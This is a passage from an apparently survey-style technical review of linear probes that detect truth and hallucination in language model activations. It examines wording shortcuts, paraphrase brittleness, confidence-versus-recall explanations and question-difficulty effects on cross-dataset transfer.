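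Transfer is asymmetric only when the shortcut predicts the label in B but is noise in A, like answer length in the earlier example. Comparing each transfer score with the score of the target's own probe can hide this. A's probe scores 0.24 less on B than B's own probe does, while B's probe scores only 0.19 less on A than A's own probe does. Transfer therefore seems to work better from B to A, because the shortcut has inflated the score of B's own probe on B. The correction based on the inverse of Φ gives 0.24 in both directions, so it treats the asymmetry as a difference in how separable the datasets are. Neither calculation shows that B is easy to separate mainly because of a shortcut.

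### What wording alone can predict

One way to look for shortcuts is to train a classifier on the text without using a language model. Garg did this for Marks and Tegmark's datasets, using the frequencies of words, word pairs and fragments of two to four characters. He tried linear and non-linear classifiers, including boosted decision trees, and chose between them using held-out training examples. The table gives the chosen classifier's accuracy on test statements from the same dataset. Guessing would score about 0.5.

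| Dataset | Accuracy from wording | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.46 | 0.40–0.52 |
| Negated cities | 0.45 | 0.39–0.50 |
| Spanish translations | 0.65 | 0.52–0.76 |
| Negated translations | 0.49 | 0.38–0.62 |
| "Larger than" | 0.99 | 0.97–1.00 |
| "Smaller than" | 0.97 | 0.96–0.99 |
| City facts joined by "and" | 0.56 | 0.50–0.62 |
| City facts joined by "or" | 0.53 | 0.48–0.59 |
| Companies | 0.53 | 0.46–0.59 |
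| Common claims | 0.62 | 0.59–0.65 |
| CounterFact statements | 0.53 | 0.52–0.54 |

Marks and Tegmark built their number datasets in a way that lets a classifier predict most labels from wording alone. They excluded multiples of ten, leaving 45 numbers and 1,980 ordered pairs. In 82% of these pairs, the tens words differ, which is enough to determine which number is larger. A classifier that compared only the tens words and guessed on the remaining pairs would be about 91% accurate. A high probe score within either number dataset is therefore weak evidence that the model represents truth.

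A classifier can't use wording alone to tell which city statements are true, because Marks and Tegmark balanced the countries across true and false statements, and a classifier without geographical knowledge can't tell where a new city is.

Garg then trained the classifier on one or two source datasets and tested it without retraining on a different target dataset. Its accuracy on the target is a floor for transfer, since it comes from wording alone.

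| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy from wording | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.00–0.00 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.32–0.37 |
| Both number datasets | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.44–0.55 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.45–0.55 |

The 0.00 follows from the dataset design, because replacing "larger" with "smaller" flips the label of every pair. The Llama-2-13B probe's 0.07 is close to this, but the 70B probe's 0.55 is far above it, so the 70B probe was not simply following the wording.

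The score of 0.35 on negated cities was caused by memorisation. No classifier could predict the truth of new city statements, so Garg's procedure chose between them almost arbitrarily. It selected boosted trees, which memorised some of the city–country pairs in the training data. The negated dataset repeats every pair with "not" inserted and the label flipped, so each memorised pair produced a mistake. The linear classifier memorised much less and scored 0.47.

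The published probe for Llama-2-70B scored 0.37 on the same transfer. That is close to 0.35, but it doesn't show that the probe also memorised pairs, because the probe could have used the association between city and country described earlier. Testing it on negated statements about cities outside its training data would help separate the two explanations. Wording doesn't explain the 13B model's score of 0.75, which is well above both 0.35 and chance.

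Wording also fails to explain the best transfers. On the last two rows of the table, the published probes scored 0.96 to 0.99 while the wording classifier was guessing. To express the difference, Garg divides the probe's lead over the floor by the largest possible lead:

(probe accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

This gives 0.94 for transfer from numbers to translations, and up to 0.98 for transfer to negated translations. Garg doesn't use the formula when the floor is far below chance. With a floor of 0.00, a probe that guessed at random would seem to have achieved half of the possible improvement.

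A floor near 0.5 rules out only shortcuts that a classifier can learn from the text of the source dataset. Number words don't appear in Spanish translations, so a wording classifier was unlikely to transfer between those two datasets. A probe might still use something that the language model computes from the text, such as how probable the sentence is. That would help with ordinary translations but not with negated ones. The transfer from cities to negated translations is therefore stronger evidence for a feature related to truth.

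Like Marks and Tegmark's scores, Garg's floors don't cover any pair of datasets in both directions, so they can't show whether wording makes transfer asymmetric. Wording probably doesn't make transfer asymmetric between the two number datasets, since a wording classifier should reverse in either direction.

### Probes that follow surface cues

A wording classifier can show that a shortcut exists, but not that a probe uses it. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes use shortcuts by reversing those in TruthfulQA, a widely used set of questions about common misconceptions. Each question has one correct and one incorrect answer.

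A logistic regression that used only six features of each answer, and not the question, had an AUROC of 0.715. The features cover negation, hedging, length and variety of vocabulary. Without the negation features, the AUROC fell to 0.592. Negation is partly relevant, because the right response to a misconception is often to deny it. But a classifier that relies on negation can't distinguish a correct denial from an incorrect one.

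Namjoo and colleagues then had a language model write 131 new questions on similar misconceptions. The false answers had the negation, hedging and extra length typical of true answers in TruthfulQA, while the true answers were plain positive statements. Another 131 questions covered neutral subjects, with answers written without regard to these features. They trained linear probes on nine models' representations of TruthfulQA and measured how often each probe preferred the true answer.

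On the reversed set, five of the nine probes did worse than chance. The probe for Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer 26.7% of the time. On the naturally written set, the same probe scored 63.4%, and all nine scored between 53% and 68%. The representations therefore contained some information that generalized to new questions, but many of the probes had combined it with surface cues.

Namjoo and colleagues reduced the problem by removing the TruthfulQA pairs that most reinforced the surface cues from the training data, leaving 476 of the original 790. Eight of the nine probes then did better on the reversed set, five of them by a statistically significant margin, and scores on the natural set did not change significantly. Random subsets of 476 pairs generally gave no such improvement, so the smaller training set wasn't responsible. The Llama probe still reached only 45.0%, which suggests that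 some misleading cues remained.

Von Klinski and colleagues also trained a probe on data that separated truth from obedience and from the probability of the text. It was the only probe they tested whose AUROC never fell below 0.900 in any of three models. They designed the training data to remove the same cues that the tests reversed, so the probe's success doesn't show that it would resist other shortcuts.

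Answer length is an even stronger shortcut in HaluEval, a set of questions with correct and hallucinated answers. The hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. Namjoo and colleagues' six features give an AUROC of 0.973 on the question-answering part of HaluEval. In TruthfulQA, length is a weaker cue, and true answers tend to be the longer ones. A probe that learned to rely on length in HaluEval would therefore probably do badly on TruthfulQA. A probe trained on TruthfulQA might do less badly on HaluEval, because negation is a more useful cue than length in TruthfulQA.

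A shortcut can also pass from one benchmark to another. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) compared 22 hallucination detection methods and found that supervised probes worked on the HaluBench benchmark, with an average AUROC of 0.879 across twelve models. On RAGTruth, where models answer from supplied documents, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. They treated HaluBench as free of wording shortcuts because a measure of text similarity scored only about 0.50 there.

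But HaluBench takes 10,000 of its 14,900 examples from HaluEval, and Namjoo and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.971 on these with their six features. A measure of text similarity can miss a difference in length. The supervised probes' success on HaluBench may therefore reflect answer length more than signs of hallucination. Testing the probes on the 4,900 examples from other sources would show how much of that success remains.

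### Brittle probes and brittle representations

If a probe fails when the wording changes, it may have learned a shortcut that no longer works, even though the activations still separate true statements from false ones. Alternatively, the activations may no longer encode whether the reworded statement is true, in which case no probe on them would do well.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) evaluates fixed probes in models fine-tuned to give incorrect answers. Directions learned from TruthfulQA scored at least 0.9997 on questions with the original wording but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases. Replacing a few words lowered scores as much as restructuring the question or translating it into another language and back. Either cause could explain the drop, because the directions stayed the same while the text changed.

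*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a transfer failure caused by the probe itself. If the truth and the answer that a prompt prescribes always determine each other in the training data, a probe can fit the labels by tracking either one. Held-out examples from the same dataset don't reveal the problem, because they have the same ambiguity. The probe can fail on new prompts even though another linear probe could recover the truth from the same activations.

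Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested the representation more directly by training new probes on the altered text. They used ten OLMo, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their four datasets were Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements, MMLU, TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA (science questions that require some reasoning). For each dataset, they added typos or stray punctuation, changed the word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, or translated the text into French or Spanish. They also tested negation, flipping the labels to match.

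Haller and colleagues used perplexity to measure how unusual each version was for the model. Perplexity is higher when the model gives the text's tokens lower probabilities. They fitted a line to show how quickly AUROC fell as average perplexity rose. A slope of zero would mean unusual text didn't make truth harder to detect.

For Llama 3.1 8B, both the linear and non-linear probes had AUROCs of at least 0.96 on the original true and false statements. As perplexity rose, their scores fell with slopes of −0.43 and −0.46, respectively. The non-linear probe's slope was similar on TruthfulQA but steeper on OpenBookQA (−0.77) and MMLU (−1.76). The decline was about as steep for MMLU questions the model had answered correctly in their original form, so it wasn't limited to facts the model didn't know.

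A slope can be steep because AUROC fell a lot or because perplexity rose only a little. The slope of −5.30 for Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU is therefore not the amount of AUROC lost. Typos may raise perplexity less in larger models, so the 70B model's steep slopes don't necessarily mean that it lost more information than smaller models. A flat slope can also mislead, because if a probe starts near chance, its AUROC can't fall much. Haller and colleagues left Llama 3.2 1B out of their comparison of model sizes for this reason.

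Their results do suggest that changes in form can make truth harder to read from the activations, even when a probe has been trained on the new form. Translation reduced AUROC more than its small effect on perplexity would suggest. But some of the drop in AUROC may come from the method. Haller and colleagues chose each layer using the original text, although a model might need more layers to process misspelled words. A typo in the name of a city or drug can also remove information that the model needs to identify it, so the altered statement isn't always equivalent to the original.

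Probes trained on negated statements, however, did as well as those trained on the originals, so Haller and colleagues concluded that earlier failures on negation came from the trained probes rather than the representation. Bao and colleagues attributed such failures to the model, but the probes they tested had not been trained on negations.

Retraining a probe on the altered text can separate the two causes of a loss. Suppose a probe scores 0.96 on ordinary text and 0.70 on text with typos, while a new probe trained on text with typos scores 0.85 on it. The drop from 0.96 to 0.85 comes from the altered text being harder to classify, and the further drop to 0.70 comes from using the wrong direction. Haller and colleagues measured only the first drop. Researchers would still need to test the original probes on the altered text and the new probes on the original text, which would also show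 whether transfer is asymmetric.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

Most truthfulness datasets contain only true and false statements, so they don't determine how a probe should score anything else. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* tests probes on statements whose truth the model can't have learned because they are about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." The tests cover 16 models and three subjects: the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words.

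Three types of probe trained only on true and false statements often assigned confident labels to invented statements. This happened even with conformal prediction, which lets a probe abstain when its scores don't clearly support one label. Some probes also produced confident labels at words such as "the" and "city", before the sentence contained a claim.

The problem can affect transfer even if every statement in the target dataset is true or false, because the model may not have learned some of the facts. Suppose a probe ranks familiar statements perfectly, but half of the true and half of the false statements in the target are unfamiliar to the model. If the probe scores the unfamiliar statements between the familiar true and familiar false ones, the AUROC is 0.875. If it scores them all like familiar true statements, the AUROC is 0.75, because it cannot separate familiar truths from unfamiliar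 falsehoods. Training on a source dataset of well-known facts does not favour the first behaviour over the second.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* proposes training three linear probes, one each for true, false and neither, and combining their outputs. This method classified statements better than the two-label probes and transferred better between the three subjects. The comparison somewhat favours it, because the two-label probes weren't trained on any "neither" examples. But the directions for "true" and "false" weren't exact opposites, whereas they would be if a single axis ran from false through unknown to true.

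How researchers label fictional and invented statements can also change what a probe learns. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate true statements from all others, including false, fictional and invented ones. They then relabelled either the fictional or the invented statements as true, retrained the probes and counted how many actually true statements the new probes no longer classified as true.

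Across 21 models, relabelling the invented statements generally did more damage than relabelling fictional ones, such as the claim that SpongeBob SquarePants's home, Bikini Bottom, is in the Pacific Ocean. The training data probably included many such fictional claims, so the activations they produce may be more similar to those for real facts. Name familiarity could therefore act as a shortcut in any dataset where true statements mention better-known things than false ones do.

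## Probes that read confidence or factual recall

The more familiar a name is to a model, the more likely the model is to recall a fact about it and to be confident in its answer. A probe could use recall or confidence to predict correctness without detecting truth. For example, if a model answers correctly when it recalls a fact and wrongly when it guesses, a probe can fit the labels by separating recall from guessing. The probe would then transfer to any dataset where right and wrong answers differ in the same way.

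### What the hypothesis predicts

The probe may be detecting recall, which is whether the model is using stored information about the subject of the question, or confidence, which is how strongly the model favours its answer over the alternatives. The two usually go together on factual questions, but a model can be confident without recall, for example about the answer to a sum it has never seen.

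Both versions predict good transfer between sets of factual questions, where many errors are guesses. The grouping of TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA in Azizian and colleagues' matrix fits this prediction. Both also predict failure on confident errors, which the model produces in much the same way as its correct answers. For mathematics, the recall version predicts weak transfer because many errors are calculation slips, not missing facts. The confidence version predicts this only if the model is as sure of its slips as of its correct results.

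Transfer could be uneven simply because datasets contain different kinds of error. If a dataset has two kinds, a probe's AUROC is the average of its AUROCs for each kind, weighted by that kind's share of the errors. Suppose a probe scores 0.93 when the errors are guesses and 0.55 when they are confident. It would score 0.87 on a dataset where 16% of the errors are confident and 0.66 on one where 70% are.

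The mix of errors could also make transfer asymmetric. A probe trained mostly on guesses would probably use only recall or confidence, so it would do badly on a dataset of confident errors. A probe trained on confident errors would have to use something else, which might also work on guesses.

Researchers measure confidence in several ways, including token probabilities, agreement between repeated samples and the confidence a model states, and these measures can differ a good deal. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used linear probes to predict two of them from the same activations. The probes explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% in a calibrated confidence score, and the two predictions were largely independent. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the directions for stated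 confidence and accuracy were almost at right angles in Qwen 2.5 7B. The angle is weak evidence by itself, but correctness probes may detect something other than stated confidence.

Some correctness probes do no better than measures of confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, activations predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for calibrated confidence. The probe in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) levelled off at about 0.66, close to the score of three confidence signals combined. Neither result suggests that the probes found more than confidence, although similar scores can come from different information.

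### Associated and unassociated hallucinations

Cheang and colleagues tested the recall version by separating errors according to how much the model relied on the subject of the question. They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. For each wrong answer, they stopped the model from attending to the person's name and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed.

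If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, the error counted as an associated hallucination. Otherwise, it counted as unassociated. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about 16% of its errors were associated.

Cheang and colleagues then trained separate probes to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers, with 1,000 examples of each class. The table gives AUROCs for these probes and for two measures of confidence.

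| Detector | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Answer probability | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Agreement between five samples | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

The probes that scored low on associated hallucinations were trained on the same kind of error, so their low scores aren't transfer failures. The scores suggest that the activations contain much less usable information about these errors. But the last-token probe still scores well above chance where answer probability doesn't, so it must use something besides that probability.

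Some of this contrast follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. By definition, unassociated errors rely on the name less than the average correct answer does, so a probe that detects reliance on the name can more easily tell them from correct answers. But the two kinds of error also differed on measurements that weren't used to sort them. In Llama's middle layers, the activation vectors for the name were about 5% shorter for unassociated errors than for correct answers, while those for associated errors were about the same length as for correct answers.

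Associated errors were more common for famous people. Among the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Among those with the most page views, 34% were unassociated and 14% were associated. Associated errors therefore made up about 1% of all errors for obscure people but 29% for famous ones. A probe that detects recall could transfer well to questions about obscure people and less well to the same questions about famous people.

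Cheang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama to refuse questions that had led to one kind of error, while still answering those it had got right. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly, so it treated associated errors much like correct answers. After training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated errors. Fine-tuning changes the model, so these figures are only indirect evidence about probes. A more direct test would be to train a probe on one kind of error and score it on the other.

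### Errors that models repeat across samples

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated errors by how consistently the model made them. For each wrong answer, they sampled 15 more answers to the same question. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original, and inconsistent otherwise.

They trained small neural networks on the last token's activations to detect each kind of error in TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. In each test, both kinds had the same number of errors and the same number of correct answers. The table gives the average AUROC over both datasets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Semantic entropy, one of the methods in the table, groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are across the groups.

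| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe from the other dataset | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Probe from the same dataset | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on self-consistent errors, because by definition the samples for these errors all agree. The probes' scores are also lower on these errors, as the confidence version predicts, but they stay well above chance even on a new dataset.

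Training on the other dataset lowers probe performance by an average of 0.06 for self-consistent errors and 0.02 for inconsistent ones. Correcting with the inverse of Φ gives c values of about 0.77 and 0.90, respectively. These are rough estimates because the formula assumes linear probes, but they suggest that what probes learn about self-consistent errors is more specific to the dataset than what they learn about inconsistent ones.

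Part of the transfer on self-consistent errors could come from how Tan and colleagues chose the examples. They required the errors, but not the correct answers, to be perfectly consistent, so a probe could learn to treat slight uncertainty as a sign of correctness. This cue would work in both datasets. It is probably weak, since semantic entropy used in reverse would score only 0.54 on average, although it would score 0.64 for one model on SciQ.

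Confident errors may matter more for more capable models. Tan and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. A probe that detects only uncertainty would therefore miss a larger share of the larger models' errors.

Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, avoided the selection problem by using only answers, both correct and incorrect, that agreed with all eight new samples. The questions came from FinQA, where a model must find figures in a company's financial filings and calculate a result. In three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, linear probes scored 0.70 to 0.77 on these confident answers. The best single confidence measure, chosen from token probabilities and the model's own judgement of its answer, scored 0.55 to 0.62.

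The probe scores still correlated with correctness at 0.23 to 0.38 after Wang removed the linear effect of every confidence measure. But surface features explain some of the probes' success. A probe trained on activations from a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights scored 0.625 in a smaller test over all answers, so 0.5 is too low a baseline.

These probes did not transfer well to TAT-QA, another set of numerical questions about company reports. Transfer in either direction lowered the probes' scores by 0.07 to 0.16, and the transferred probes usually did worse than the target dataset's own confidence measures. The probes had therefore learned something beyond confidence, but it was of little use on a similar dataset. This fits a weaker form of the hypothesis, in which confidence transfers and the rest of what the probes learn is mostly specific to the source dataset. Scoring the transferred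 probes separately on confident and unsure answers would test this.

Two other studies compare confidence with correctness. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) reports that in all four representations it examined, the correctness signal weakened as the model's confidence rose. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC on TruthfulQA of 0.58 for semantic entropy and 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. Semantic entropy scores low because models often repeat the misconceptions in TruthfulQA confidently. But surface cues in TruthfulQA's answers also help probes, so probably only part of the gap reflects the model's knowledge of the truth.

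### Probes that see only entropy

If probes transfer between datasets by reading confidence, a probe whose only input is a measure of uncertainty should transfer well. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) built such a probe in *TriLens*. They used the logit lens, which treats a vector from inside the model as if it were the final one and converts it into probabilities for the next token. The entropy of these probabilities is low when one token dominates and high when many are plausible.

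TriLens records three entropies in each layer: one for the attention update, one for the feed-forward update and one for the token's vector after both. For Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, this gives 84 numbers. A small neural network then predicts from these whether the answer is hallucinated. The numbers measure only how concentrated the probabilities are, not which tokens the model favours.

Yang and colleagues compared TriLens with two other probes, SAPLMA and ICR Probe, on HaluEval, SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA and TriviaQA. SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's method, trains a neural network on the activations themselves. ICR Probe uses one number per layer to summarise how that layer changes the vectors. The last column of the table is a rough estimate of c from the two averages.

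| Probe | Average on the source dataset | Average on other datasets | Estimated c |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriLens | 0.907 | 0.848 | 0.78 |
| ICR Probe | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.68 |
| SAPLMA | 0.778 | 0.678 | 0.60 |

TriLens had the best score on all 12 pairs of different datasets, and none of its scores fell below 0.79. Part of its lead comes from doing better on the source datasets, but the estimates of c suggest that it also kept more of its accuracy when transferred. ICR Probe uses only a third as many numbers and transferred less well, so a small input doesn't fully explain why TriLens transferred better.

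These results show that measures of uncertainty inside the model can be enough for good transfer between sets of questions, but not that probes trained on full activations use the same information. SAPLMA's input included the vectors from which some of these entropies are calculated, but it may have relied on features that worked only in the source dataset. Researchers could test whether confidence is what transfers by removing from the activations whatever predicts the entropies, then retraining the probes. If it is, transfer should collapse even if scores on the source datasets stay high.

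TriLens may also detect more than ordinary confidence. The average entropy of the model's output probabilities scored 0.59 to 0.74 across the four datasets and three models, compared with 0.81 to 0.94 for TriLens. TriLens could be responding to a pattern across layers, such as uncertainty that falls and then rises, even when the model is equally confident in its final answer.

The choice of datasets further limits the result. Yang and colleagues used the labels supplied with HaluEval and SQuAD 2.0 and measured the entropies by running existing text through the model. For HaluEval, the entropies therefore reflect how the model processes someone else's answer, not how sure it is of its own. HaluEval's correct and hallucinated answers also differ in length, which could affect the entropies. All four datasets involve answering questions in words, so the matrix doesn't show whether TriLens would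 transfer to mathematics.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) offers a more direct comparison because it changes the label instead of the input. It compares linear probes trained on activations to predict semantic entropy with probes trained to predict correctness. The entropy probes were better at detecting hallucinations on unseen tasks, which supports the idea that models represent uncertainty more consistently across tasks than correctness. The entropy probes were also trained without correctness labels, so they had less opportunity to learn shortcuts linked to those labels.

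### Why mathematics may differ

Many of the confident wrong answers that Wang found on FinQA were calculation errors, in which the model used the right figures but reached the wrong result. A classifier that combined several confidence measures scored only 0.50 to 0.56 on these errors, while the probes scored 0.70 to 0.74. A probe that had learned to detect uncertainty on trivia questions would probably miss many such errors.

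Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found another difference between factual questions and mathematics. They used a model's activations at the end of a question to predict whether it would answer correctly, then tried to make the same prediction from another model's activations. If correctness depends on what a particular model has stored, its own activations should predict it better than another model's.

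At first, probes on a model's own activations predicted whether it would answer correctly about as well as probes on another model's activations. Gemma 2 9B's own activations had a small advantage on factual questions, but those of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B did not. However, any two of these models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe could predict one model's success fairly well by detecting whether another model was likely to succeed.

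Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now gave a higher AUROC in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 0.015 to 0.034. On two maths datasets, the difference ranged from −0.060 to 0.012, with no consistent advantage. The factual advantage appeared from about layer 10 to 15 and grew in later layers, which is consistent with the model retrieving stored facts.

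This helps explain why a probe that detects recall might work across factual datasets but not on mathematics. But the effect is small, so most of what these probes used to predict factual correctness was also available in another model. When Ashuach and colleagues added the larger Qwen3-32B, the advantage remained on TriviaQA and HotpotQA but became less consistent on Mintaka, the third factual dataset. Their probes also read the question before the model had done any calculation, so they couldn't detect later mistakes.

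In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B sums of two three-digit numbers and probed its activations where such a slip occurs, at the equals sign just before the result. Some of their detectors used one probe to predict the hundreds digit the model would write and another to predict the correct digit, then flagged an error if the two disagreed. Others used a single network trained on whether the model's digit was correct. Most reached over 90% accuracy on balanced data, where guessing would give 50%.

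Sun and colleagues thought it unlikely that the probe for the correct digit was doing the addition itself, because the digits of both numbers were already readable at layer 5, while the correct result became readable only much later. They suggest that the model computes partial information about the right answer but sometimes fails to use it.

They next applied the detectors to word problems from GSM8K that required only addition. When the model wrote each step as an equation, detectors trained on bare sums identified errors with about 85% accuracy, and detectors trained on these steps did about as well. When the model could write its reasoning freely, the best detector, trained on bare sums with a wider range of numbers, reached 72%.

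Probes for mathematical errors can therefore transfer between settings when the underlying operation stays the same. They probably won't work on trivia, which has no digits to compare. An arithmetic dataset can thus look isolated in a matrix of mostly factual questions, even if its signal transfers well within arithmetic.

The arithmetic results don't rule out confidence as the shared signal. Sun and colleagues compared their detectors with guessing the more common label, not with the model's token probabilities. If the model splits its probability between two neighbouring digits when it makes a mistake, a single network could learn to detect that split. Sun and colleagues also tested transfer only from bare sums to word problems, so we can't tell from their results whether transfer is weaker in one direction.

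Obeso and colleagues trained probes to detect invented details and found that they also detected wrong answers on MATH. This is the strongest evidence against a sharp division between facts and mathematics. If the probes read factual recall, there is no reason to expect this result. If they read confidence, that can explain it, provided the models were less sure of their wrong solutions. But the probes also seem to use more than uncertainty. On long factual answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe scored 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty. Testing the probes on wrong MATH answers that the model repeats in every sample would show whether they still work when the model is confident.

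## Differences in question difficulty

A model tends to be less confident on hard questions than on easy ones, so a probe that seems to detect errors may mostly be detecting difficulty. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out that most studies predicting a model's success from its activations do not control for difficulty, although other researchers have decoded difficulty itself from activations.

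### Success rate, steps and spread

"Difficulty" can mean how often the model gets the questions right, how many steps it takes to check a statement, or how widely the questions in one dataset vary. Each can make transfer uneven in a different way.

A model's success rate has no direct effect on AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common each label is. It matters more for training, because a model that gets nearly everything right gives a probe few errors to learn from, and those few may be unusual. The success rate can also depend on the set-up. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports that 61% of a small model's GSM8K answers were scored as correct when the model could write at most 224 tokens. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94% of the answers that the scoring program could read were correct. Many of the "errors" under the shorter limit were therefore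 unfinished solutions, and a probe trained on them could succeed by predicting which solutions will be long.

The number of steps a question requires affects probe accuracy because the model has to carry out those steps before a probe can detect the result. If the activations at the probed token contain little information about whether a long calculation is right, every probe will score low on that dataset, and a probe trained on it will have little signal to learn from.

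When questions vary widely in difficulty, a probe can score well just by detecting which ones are easy. Suppose dataset A has equal numbers of easy questions, which the model gets right 90% of the time, and hard ones, which it gets right 10% of the time. A probe that detects only whether a question is easy scores 0.90 on A. In dataset B, the model has a 50% chance of getting each question right. Its overall success rate is the same as on A, but the probe scores 0.50 because no question is easier than any other.

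The spread of difficulty can also make transfer asymmetric. Suppose that, besides cues to difficulty, the activations contain a weaker signal about the answer itself, which gives an AUROC of 0.76 on both datasets. A probe trained on B has to use this signal, so it scores 0.76 on A. A probe trained on A uses it too, but gives far more weight to whatever marks a question as easy, such as being short. If half of B's questions are short and half are long, but length is unrelated to success there, half of the right–wrong pairs will differ in length. The probe from A will rank those pairs by length and be right half the time. It will rank the other pairs by the weaker signal, for an overall score of 0.63. If all of B's questions were equally long, it would score 0.76.

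Kazei describes an extreme case in which a benchmark mixes easy questions about the period the model's training data covers with questions about later events. The model can't know about those events, so a probe can predict correctness by detecting that a question mentions 2025. Kazei added obscure questions about the earlier period, which models often get wrong. He also compared each probe with a classifier that used only features of the prompt, such as its year, subject and length.

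Orgad and colleagues built their matrix from one answer per question. Each AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, so the two answers in every pair also come from different questions. The matrix therefore can't show whether a probe uses the difference between the answers, the difference between the questions, or both.

### Probes that see only the question

A probe that reads only the question can't detect a mistake in the answer, so it shows how far question-level signals transfer on their own. In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado and colleagues recorded activations from six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters at the last token of the question, before the model answered. They trained difference-of-means probes on TriviaQA to predict whether its answer would be right.

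Two other predictors served as comparisons for the probes. One was a classifier trained on the same TriviaQA labels, but given only an embedding of the question from a separate OpenAI model. The other was the confidence each model stated when asked, which required no training. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

| Tested on | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
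| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On TriviaQA, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, so a trivia question's wording and subject are good predictors of whether a model will get it wrong. But the classifier transferred less well than the probe. On the four new datasets other than GSM8K, the probe beat both the text classifier and the model's stated confidence, with two exceptions. The text classifier was better for Qwen 2.5 7B on Olympic medals, and stated confidence was better for Llama 3.3 70B on arithmetic.

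The probes must have used information that the text classifier missed, but that information may not be about one particular model's abilities. In Ashuach and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, another model's activations predicted success nearly as well as the model's own. For example, a probe could detect that a city is obscure, and questions about obscure cities are hard for most models.

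Probes trained on trivia worked well on arithmetic questions such as "What is 5 plus 2?", and for five of the six models they scored higher on these than on TriviaQA. In mathematics they failed only on GSM8K's word problems, so a simple division between facts and calculation doesn't explain the results. A model may be able to detect from the numbers alone whether a sum is easy, but its success on a word problem depends on several steps it has not yet taken.

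That can't be the whole explanation, because the activations do contain some information about GSM8K before the answer begins. Probes trained on GSM8K classified 65% to 67% of its questions correctly, on what appears to be a balanced scale where guessing gives 50%. Probes trained on TriviaQA got 50%. About 2,560 trivia questions were enough to match the results from the full training set of 48,540, but GSM8K scores stayed near chance however many were used. The direction learned from trivia seems to be the wrong one for word problems.

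The same comparison shows that a cut-off can fail even when the ranking transfers. For Ministral 8B, the TriviaQA probe had an AUROC of 0.84 on cities, but its accuracy was only 50% with the cut-off from TriviaQA. A probe trained on cities had an accuracy of 77%.

Cencerrado and colleagues also trained a probe on each of the other datasets. The one trained on TriviaQA transferred best overall, while those trained on narrower datasets transferred well in some cases and badly in others. They suggest that because TriviaQA is varied, a probe trained on it has fewer dataset-specific cues to rely on. The wide range of difficulty among trivia questions may also help, since the signal that transferred was by design about the questions.

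### Two answers to the same question

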